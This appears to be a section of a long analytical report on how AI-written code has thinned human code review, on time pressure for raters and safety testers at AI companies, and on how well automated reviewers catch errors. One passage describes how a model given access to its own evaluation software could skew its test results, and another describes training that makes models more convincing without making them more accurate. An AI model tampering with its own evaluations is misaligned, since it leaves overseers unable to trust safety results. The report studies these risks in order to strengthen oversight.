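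These percentages don't show how much the counts grew, so the table applies them to the growth in pull request volume, starting from 1,000 in early 2025.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Approved silently | 500 | 1,460 | 2.9 times |
| Did not review the change | 110 | 990 | 9 times |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |

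People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes without any human comment grew fourfold, from 610 to about 2,450, and the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

As the review load grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews with written comments, and most of the extra work seems to have received a quick approval or no human review at all.

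A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. A correct ten-line change may need none, and a person has less to add if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the problems. Some of the fall in human comments could therefore be a sensible division of labour, provided the AI reviewer catches the problems that people used to catch.

In He and colleagues' data, review became thinner for all kinds of code, which fits a shortage of time better than automation bias towards the AI that wrote the code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers may still have trusted the AI that reviewed the code, however, and by 2026 there were few unlabelled changes left to compare.

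Late in the period, the company also began to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Some of the unreviewed changes in the table therefore reflect a management decision about what people should check, and the data can't separate these from changes that reviewers had no time for. Overall delays fell because a much smaller share of changes went through human review with comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests reviewed this way took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. The review figures come from one company, with no comparison group.

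### Reverts, fixes and hidden errors

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke, so reverts should have become more common if thinner review had let much more bad code through. He et al. take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but they don't claim that quality didn't decline at all.

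The revert rate is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many errors authors make and how many reviewers miss. Suppose 10% of changes once contained a serious defect and reviewers missed 30% of those defects, so 3% of changes had to be reverted. If AI halves the defect rate to 5% but hurried reviewers miss 60% of defects, the revert rate is still 3%, because the doubled miss rate has cancelled the benefit of better code.

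Reverts also reveal only the failures that somebody notices and finds easier to undo than to repair, so they miss a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. When AI can write a repair in minutes, developers have less reason to revert. A constant revert rate also means more failures as the number of changes grows. At 1%, 1,000 changes lead to 10 reverts and 3,100 lead to 31.

Bug fixes increased faster than other work. He and colleagues estimate that fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which would raise their share from about 14% to 20%. This could mean that AI-written code had more bugs, or equally that developers used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. AI also writes titles that are easier to classify as fixes, which could inflate the increase.

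The researchers therefore checked what developers did in the week after their changes were merged. Those with AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing their own mistakes. The check didn't cover repairs by colleagues or establish whether a fix concerned the same code.

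Evidence from open-source projects is somewhat reassuring about the AI-written code itself. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with the same number by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, the agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the data end in November 2025. The comparison also can't show whether more careful review would have caught more of the bugs that remained in the agents' code.

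### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Newman and colleagues conducted their 24 interviews at Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work, and then surveyed developers there in July and August 2026, using 2,590 responses. The questions below asked how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI, and about 240 to 320 people answered each one. The remaining answers were neutral.

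| Experience of reviewing | More than before, or agree | Less than before, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors who couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Feeling mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |

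More than half (56%) also found it harder to keep up with the number and pace of reviews, while 22% found it easier. In a separate question about current work, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted.

Far more respondents said that descriptions of code changes lacked necessary context less often than said they lacked it more often, probably because AI writes descriptions readily. There was no clear change in how often colleagues merged code before the respondent could review it.

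Interviewees said the pressure came from long queues, colleagues waiting for approval and managers who expected AI to speed everything up. One said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said they needed to merge three pull requests a week, and a third complained that managers didn't allow for reviewing time at all. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, since merging a change counts towards a performance review and carefully reading someone else's change may not.

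Yet among respondents who had used AI for reviewing, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. It had made reviewing faster for 68% and slower for 11%. Respondents most often used it to understand a change.

These answers are compatible with the complaints. Most of the survey's questions about burdens and most of its questions about AI reviewing went to different people. A tool can also improve every review while total review time rises, because there are more reviews to do. If AI cuts a good review from 30 minutes to 20, someone with eight reviews a week needs 160 minutes instead of 240. If the number of reviews then doubles, the same person needs 320 minutes.

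In line with this, people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers are probably more likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't mean AI caused the difficulty. But the survey suggests that giving reviewers an AI tool is not enough to clear the queue.

Part of the reason may be that AI comments also need checking. In the survey, 28% said that AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. After adopting it, the projects' maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, or about a quarter more comments in total.

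Only 9% of the people invited to the Microsoft survey gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Newman and colleagues invited people who had recently posted a comment on the company's development platform, so they probably missed some reviewers who approve code without commenting. Respondents also had to remember what reviewing was like before AI, and nobody compared their answers with the errors they missed.

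### Lighter reviews, but fewer unreviewed changes

One finding from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub suggests that people check AI-written changes less carefully as they get used to them. Another seems to conflict with it, suggesting that people have stopped merging such changes without looking at them.

The evidence for growing carelessness comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

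Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habituation, where people inspect less after a run of good experiences. They found that approvals rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the date, which counts against the idea that the agents had simply improved. General leniency doesn't explain it either, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' changes rose.

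But the researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates that year. The median person did 17 reviews, so the effect of experience is also hard to separate from that of time. The researchers cite the fact that people who began approving more also commented less as further evidence for habituation. This would happen under almost any explanation, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

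The approval rate is also hard to interpret because one pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval, but if the author fixes everything after the first comment, the share is one in two. The approval rate can therefore rise because changes need fewer rounds of review, even if reviewers are just as strict.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in the GitHub study that prompted their theory. They collected the full histories of 2,860 public projects with both human and agent contributions. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agent changes had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The GitHub study shares two authors with the study of the doubled target.

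Both findings can be true because people can review more changes while writing fewer comments on each. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, so their data exclude changes merged without review. If people at first review 50 of 100 agent changes and write 1.01 comments on each, they write about 51 comments. If they later review 88 of 100 and write 0.79 comments on each, the total rises to about 70. The study periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, soon after the fall in unreviewed changes began.

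The GitHub trend is also the opposite of the one at He and colleagues' company, where the share of changes with human review fell. Different incentives may explain this. The company had a public target for merged changes, while many open-source maintainers have no quota and receive code from strangers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI changes from newcomers at least a minor issue. Maintainers who have had to clean up after such changes have good reason to review code before merging it.

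### How the method can reverse the result

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they count reviews. For example, it is unclear whether a developer who asks an agent to write code and then reads it has reviewed it independently. The table shows who took part in reviewing the average project's changes over the whole period.

| Human review | Agent changes | Human-written changes |
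|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Review of AI-written code can look much weaker or much stronger than review of human code in the same records, depending on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the person who ran it is the author, and only the last two rows count as independent review. The figures are then 25.4% for agent changes and 48.0% for human ones. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent changes rises to 65.5%.

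The stricter count seems more useful for judging whether review catches errors. The person who ran the agent didn't write the code and may well notice mistakes in it, but is likely to miss a misunderstanding in the original request, and also wants the change merged. The fall in unreviewed changes is therefore less reassuring, because much of the new review may come from the people who ran the agents. Agarwal and colleagues found only modest growth in review by anyone else.

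The unreviewed share also depends on whether it is calculated across all changes or per project. If nine projects each review all ten of their agent changes and a tenth merges 910 without review, 91% of all changes go unreviewed, but the average project leaves 10% unreviewed and the median project none. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the median project left almost no changes unreviewed in any month, so projects that often merged changes without review were a minority from the start. Projects also seem to have skipped review more often where they saw less risk. Among those that merged some agent changes without review, the unreviewed share was 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes.

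*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review became less common in open-source projects for AI research and development, and that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. But the gap in review between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributors instead of pull request volume. The decline was also smaller among projects that stayed active throughout. New projects with little review can lower the average even if review practices in existing projects stay the same.

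In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Reviewers can be stricter with AI than with colleagues and still become less strict with both as their load grows, which would fit the trends at the company He and colleagues studied. Greater strictness with AI fits Yu and colleagues' data less well, because by June 2025 the reviewers in that data approved agents' changes more readily than human ones. Some survey respondents may have described the standard they would like to keep rather than the one they apply when their queue is full.

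### Time in the queue and time spent reading

Two companies that sell software for measuring engineering teams have published figures from much larger groups of developers. Both also sell remedies for the problems they report, so their interpretations need some caution.

Pearson (2026) presents data from LinearB in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*. AI-generated pull requests waited more than 16 hours on average before a reviewer picked them up, compared with about 200 minutes for those written without AI. Once review began, it took about 194 minutes for AI-generated changes and 252 for the others. The two stages together took roughly 19 hours for an AI-generated change and seven and a half for one written without AI. The longer total for AI-generated changes came from waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers gave them more attention.

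Pearson thinks the shorter reviews were probably superficial, which is possible, particularly since AI-assisted changes tended to be about two and a half times as large. But a reviewer can also reject an obviously bad change quickly without being careless, and only 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 84.5% of the others.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses data on 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, and the median time in review by 441.5%. Pull requests merged without any review, by a person or by AI, rose by 31.3%. This is a relative increase, so the share of unreviewed changes could have risen from 5% to 6.6% or from 40% to 52.5%.

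The most alarming figure from Faros AI is a 242.7% rise in incidents, such as outages, per pull request. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros AI also reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures probably come from different sets of teams, since a measure needed data from only six companies to be included. Quarters with high AI use also tend to be recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over the two years. The data are consistent with more errors going uncaught, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

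The three sources that separate waiting from reviewing agree about the first and disagree about the second:

| Comparison | Wait for first review | Time from first review to the end |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: AI-labelled and other changes | 15% longer | 20% longer |
| Pearson: AI-generated and unassisted changes | Over 16 hours, against about 200 minutes | 194 minutes, against 252 |
| Faros AI: quarters of high and low AI use | 156.6% longer | 441.5% longer |

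None of these figures measures checking time per item. Suppose a reviewer opens a change at 4 p.m., asks a question, and approves the change at 10 a.m. the next day after the author replies. The record shows 18 hours in review, though the reviewer may have read the code for 15 minutes. Recorded review time can therefore rise while reviewers spend less time checking. Yu and colleagues' data have the same problem. The median time from opening a pull request to submitting a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments decreased, and they attribute the extra hours mainly to waiting in the queue.

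A review tool could log how long each file stays open on a reviewer's screen and whether the reviewer scrolls to the end. This would measure the time spent checking more closely than the interval between two clicks does, although a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

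## Checking under time pressure inside AI companies

Companies that build AI models also use them to write code, so they face the same review problem as other software firms. They rely on people to rate their models' answers, and on staff and outside testers to look for dangers before a release. Most public information about the pace of this work comes from leaked documents, interviews, a union-run survey and the companies' own safety reports. These sources describe time pressure in some detail but rarely measure its effect on accuracy.

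### What companies do with human ratings

In a typical rating task, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the main model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists this method alongside training on feedback from AI. Anthropic's crowd workers also do safety evaluations and adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model misbehave. A mistake in this work can therefore teach a model the wrong thing or make it look better than it is.

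One careless rating does little harm if the company collects several for each answer. Suppose a careful rating takes ten minutes and is right 80% of the time, while a hurried one takes five. If raters make unrelated mistakes, this is what it takes for the majority to be right about 90% of the time:

| Pace | Each rater is right | Raters needed | Total rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 3 | 30 minutes |
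| Hurried, small loss | 75% | 5 | 25 minutes |
| Hurried, large loss | 60% | about 40 | about 200 minutes |

A company can sensibly hurry its raters if they lose only a little accuracy, but a large loss wastes money. Adding more raters won't help if they all make the same mistake. For example, if hurried raters all prefer the more confident answer, training will reward confidence. Wen and colleagues' experiment with time-limited evaluators showed how such training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

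### Timers and unfamiliar subjects

The most detailed account of raters' time limits is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 US data workers, who rate, label or moderate content, and interviewed 15 of them. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week.

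A worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. The worker said that anyone who took ten minutes was still paid for five. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. On some projects, workers who ran out of time earned nothing for the task.

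Competition between contractors can add to the pressure. Another worker recalled the person in charge of all rating projects for Google telling raters, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because their employer had not yet won the contract.

The respondents volunteered through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The survey also asked about time limits only once, so it can't show whether they have shrunk. Complaints about the pace predate the survey. Bloomberg had interviewed contract workers who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They reportedly worked at "breakneck speeds", according to Popular Science's summary of the Bloomberg report, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

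Contractors may already have the data to settle whether short time limits cause mistakes. The Telus worker's employer graded raters every week on quality-control tasks, and a worker at another contractor, GlobalLogic, described a 97% accuracy target. If those tasks have known answers, a contractor could compare the same raters' scores before and after the limit changed. The comparison would need to include hard tasks, since people can get simple ones right even in a hurry.

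More time helps little when a rater doesn't know the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip questions about Gemini, its AI model, just because they lacked the expertise. Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure performance in aggregate.

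That is a fair answer if Google separates judgements of style from judgements of fact. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is well organised, but may give it a high overall score even when the dose is wrong. Google's statement didn't explain how it uses the notes, so it is unclear whether they prevent this.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87% of data workers regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained to do. That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37% who said it happened at least once a month. A more useful figure is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more.

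Layoffs can also leave each rater with more to do. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, and that one team learned its workload would rise. If the total amount of work stayed the same, each remaining rater would have about 29% more, but Fraizer doesn't report the total.

GlobalLogic also stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions while still expecting 97% accuracy. To save time, the hurried Pap smear screeners in Indianapolis had also stopped showing difficult slides to colleagues. But GlobalLogic imposed its restriction during a union campaign, so speed may not have been the reason. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for working conditions.

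### When finishing quickly looks suspicious

Some AI companies have a reason to slow raters down. Cox reported from leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI uses contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and help improve its models. Cox's follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), describes projects that can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Other contractors review their work for signs that they used AI, such as finishing very quickly.

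Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, said it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it catches. If a rater copies an AI's opinion, the company no longer gets an independent human check.

A person can also take a long time and still give a useless rating. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Someone who did this slowly would look careful in a record of time per task.

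### Days to test a new model

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers of the newer o3 had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought more powerful models called for more caution. All three articles rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they don't confirm it independently.

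The difference between six months and a few days doesn't show how much testing each model received. A team of the same size working at the same pace would do about 4% as much testing in one week as in 26. A larger team could do more, and testers can reuse methods they developed for earlier models.

Software can also do in hours the checking that would take people weeks. Anthropic used automated audits to assess thousands of transcripts of Opus 4.6's behaviour, as part of a safety evaluation it called the most comprehensive it had attempted. One person reading 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would need 500 hours. Larger samples are more likely to include rare problems. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including an example, while a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

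Working out what an unexpected test result means can take a person days, however fast the tests run. Automated tests save time on questions with clear answers, but they can become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored so well on Anthropic's tests of AI research ability that the scores alone could no longer rule out a higher risk level. Anthropic instead based that decision mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a small internal survey, and said future evaluations might depend more on expert judgement.

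Frequent releases make checking harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), wrote that Anthropic's releases were a month or two apart and that outside testers got only days. If a team needs eight weeks to evaluate each model, a release every six months leaves about 18 weeks to develop harder tests, while a release every two months leaves less than one week.

Mowshowitz also complained that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. The card does include work by outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Mowshowitz objected to the quality of the evidence rather than to the model itself, and expected to have supported the release if the testing had been adequate.

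### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated the model, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own test results, and that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" as models improve and schedules stay tight.

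A mistake in this software could mislead a company even if the model has no harmful goals. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model completes a dangerous task in more than 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 30%, but a bug makes the scoring program crash on half of the successes and record them as failures. The report then shows a plausible 15%, and the company leaves out the safeguards. A reviewer who only checked that the program ran would miss the bug, but one who had time to read some of the failed attempts would probably notice it.

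Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals. That argument is partly circular, because some of the findings may have relied on software the model had helped repair. Outside tests and people's experience using the model before release provide some independent support.

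AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, praised Anthropic for publishing these details but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Companies that disclose less may face the same pressure, so Anthropic's admission doesn't mean its checking was worse than theirs.

### Who reads the code

The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how carefully people check it. The software company that set out to double its pull requests ended up merging many changes without human review, but reviewers at another company with the same share of AI-written code could read every line.

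AI companies' disclosures about their own review practices are incomplete. The OpenAI team that built an internal product with agents made human review optional, but that rule may not apply to the code that trains or tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic warned about staff accepting code they don't fully understand, but didn't estimate how often this happens.

Anthropic also asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could fully take over an entry-level, remote research or engineering job. None thought it could with the tools available then or expected soon, though some thought it might with much better tools. The question was about the whole job, so staff may still have handed over many individual tasks without checking them closely. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and employees may answer differently about newer models.

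Checking can take time without appearing in a count of reviews. Tahlia Kirk, a contractor who works on Google projects as a technical writer at Accenture, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day responding to complaints about errors. They searched old versions of a text to prove that the client's AI tool had introduced the mistakes, but had to fix them either way. That would leave six hours of an eight-hour day for writing and other checking.

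Many coding errors at an AI company, such as a broken expenses page, are no worse than they would be at any other firm. An error in training or safety testing can do more harm because the company may copy it into a product that millions of people use. If a flaw causes one harmful answer in 100,000 and the model gives a billion answers a day, the flaw causes 10,000 harmful answers a day. Companies can quickly correct a model that runs on their own servers if they notice the flaw, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

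A flaw can also carry over from one model to the next if a company uses the flawed model to write training code or grade answers for its successor. Tests that the older model repaired may fail to reveal the flaw.

### What companies would have to publish

To judge whether an AI company rushes its own checking, outsiders would need to know how many items its staff and contractors check and how many hours they spend on them. The figures should separate high-risk work, such as safety tests, from routine work, because an average could hide a two-minute check of something important. For code, the company could report what share of changes someone other than the author read, and how many of those the reader approved without comment. For model testing, it could report how many hours staff and outside testers had with the final version, and how many unexplained results remained at release.

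Hours alone don't show whether people find mistakes. A company could plant known errors in rating tasks, code changes and copies of its evaluation software, then publish the share that checkers caught at different workloads. It would need to plant many errors, because catching all of 10 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 26%, while catching all of 100 lowers that upper limit to about 3%. The company could keep the errors themselves secret, so that neither raters nor models learn what to look for, and have an outside auditor confirm that they were realistic.

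## Whether automated checkers can replace lost human time

A shortage of human checking time would matter much less if software could find the same errors. Some software teams already rely on automated checking. At the company that doubled its output, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026, and Monperrus argues that routine human review should end. Automated checks find many errors, including some that people overlook. How far they can replace people depends on whether anyone has defined a correct result and on which errors the software misses.

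### What software can settle

Type checks, tests and formal proofs take almost no human time once someone has set them up. A type checker rejects code that tries to add a name to a number. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof can cover every possible input. But tests and proofs compare a program with a description of what it should do, and that description may be wrong. If a payroll program and its tests both use last year's tax rates, the tests will pass even though the program calculates pay incorrectly.

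Liang sorts tasks by novelty and verifiability. Novelty, ν, is the share of decisions that the AI can't infer from what it already knows. Verifiability, v, is how far software can check the result. Both run from 0 to 1, and an illustrative formula gives the human effort per decision:

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

One unit is the effort of explaining one novel decision to the AI. The first term is the effort of explaining what is wanted, which shrinks when the AI can use automated checks to correct itself. The second is human checking, and the third is coordination. With novelty set at 0.1 for familiar tasks and 0.8 for new ones, the formula gives these results:

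| Task | Novelty | Verifiability | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug fix | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Standard report | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| New algorithm with a set of tests | 0.8 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Product strategy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.87 |

Liang chose the weights rather than measuring them, so only the pattern matters. Perfect automated checking removes the human checking in both coding tasks, but the new algorithm still takes more than four times as much effort as the routine fix. A failed test shows that an answer is wrong but not what the right answer is.

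Tests can also be too weak. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 14,446 AI-written patches (code changes meant to fix a reported problem) that had passed a widely used benchmark's tests. Stricter tests rejected 18.6% of them. But when Shen and colleagues looked closely at 55 wrong patches, an AI judge concluded that for 32 of them the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Someone still has to decide whether a test is fair to the request.

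A formal proof can also miss a defect, because it establishes only its own formal statement and can't reveal that the statement leaves out part of the requirement. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used 12 small programming tasks, each in a correct and a defective version with its own formal proof. All 24 proofs passed. An AI auditor that compared the formal statements with the requirements found 10 of the 12 defects and raised no false alarms.

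Teams can check their tests by making small, deliberate changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites a system that caught 86–100% of such changes in four subject areas. But tests that catch every change may still describe the wrong behaviour. Farrag argues that reliability now depends more on careful specification than on the models' ability.

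### What AI code reviewers find

AI reviewers can read a request and judge whether the code fulfils it, so they can find mistakes that no test covers. Early tools mixed their useful comments with many unhelpful ones. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored 7,416 comments by 29 review bots. Average relevance was 6.9 out of 10, and it tended to be lower when bots posted more comments on the same change.

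Newer tools seem to be more accurate. The software engineer Osmani (2026) reports in *Agentic Code Review* that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings from the company's own review tool as incorrect. The figure comes from Anthropic, and a correct finding can still be trivial.

Chowdhury and Ferdous also compared AI-written changes reviewed only by AI tools with those reviewed only by people. Developers merged 45.2% of the AI-reviewed changes and 68.4% of the human-reviewed ones, and abandoned 34.9% and 21.6% respectively. In 60% of the abandoned AI-reviewed changes, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security holes. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments contributed to abandonment, but they didn't score the comments on merged changes, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have ignored changes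 they didn't want, leaving a bot as the only reviewer.

A tool can make useful comments and still miss serious errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 174 code changes with known defects. Judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third, but they used older models that mostly read the changed lines without exploring the rest of the code.

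Automated reviewers that can explore the code do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people found the rest later. Counting only its five top-ranked findings, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its average across the two groups was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review cost about three dollars and took ten minutes.

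The detection rates of the models tested fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Yang and colleagues counted only known bugs, so they didn't measure how many false alarms developers would face.

Shen and colleagues set a harder task, because their wrong patches had already passed one set of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches at high effort and 67% at low effort, where it approved some without any recorded reasoning. It rejected only 6% of the correct ones. If a sixth of incoming patches were wrong, high-effort review would raise the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 91% among those accepted. The true miss rate may be lower, given the doubts about the stricter tests. Without the 32 disputed patches, too few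 remain to confirm that more effort helps.

A stricter reviewer can catch almost every defect, but it also objects to sound work. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in scientific software. Automated tests stopped 18, and an AI reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The same reviewer rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 changes were defective, it would catch 49 of them and reject about 550 others. Most of its objections to the changes without planted defects identified real weaknesses, so some of the work of handling these rejections would be worthwhile, but a person or another system would still have to sort through about 600 of them.

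### Errors that both checkers miss

Suppose reviewers have to find 1,000 errors, and a person and an AI each miss 20% of them. The share that gets past both is

person's miss rate × AI's miss rate on the errors the person missed

If the AI's misses are unrelated to the person's, the AI also misses 20% of the person's 200 misses, so 40 errors get through. If both tend to miss the same kinds of error and the AI misses half of the 200, 100 get through.

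| Who checks | Errors that get through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 20% |
| AI alone | 200 | 20% |
| Both, with unrelated misses | 40 | 4% |
| Both, when the AI misses half of what the person missed | 100 | 10% |
| AI checks, and the person approves without looking | 200 | 20% |

If the person stops checking because the AI has already checked, all 200 errors the AI misses get through, as many as before the company bought the tool. If the person still checks but misses 60% of errors, and those misses are unrelated to the AI's, 120 get through. That is three times as many as when a careful person and the AI both check, but fewer than the careful person would miss alone.

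Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation with real bugs. People missed about half of the bugs, and Opus 5 missed 28.1%. If these misses were unrelated, about 14% of the bugs would have escaped both. In fact 17.9% did, so people and Opus 5 missed the same bugs more often than chance would predict, but each still caught some that the other missed. Removing the people would have raised the share that escaped from 17.9% to 28.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because the sample can't include bugs that nobody has found.

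The calculation also assumes that people review as carefully with AI as they did without it. Most developers in the Microsoft survey who had used AI for reviewing said it improved their reviews. But Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones or save time. People using prescribing software missed more errors when it failed to warn them.

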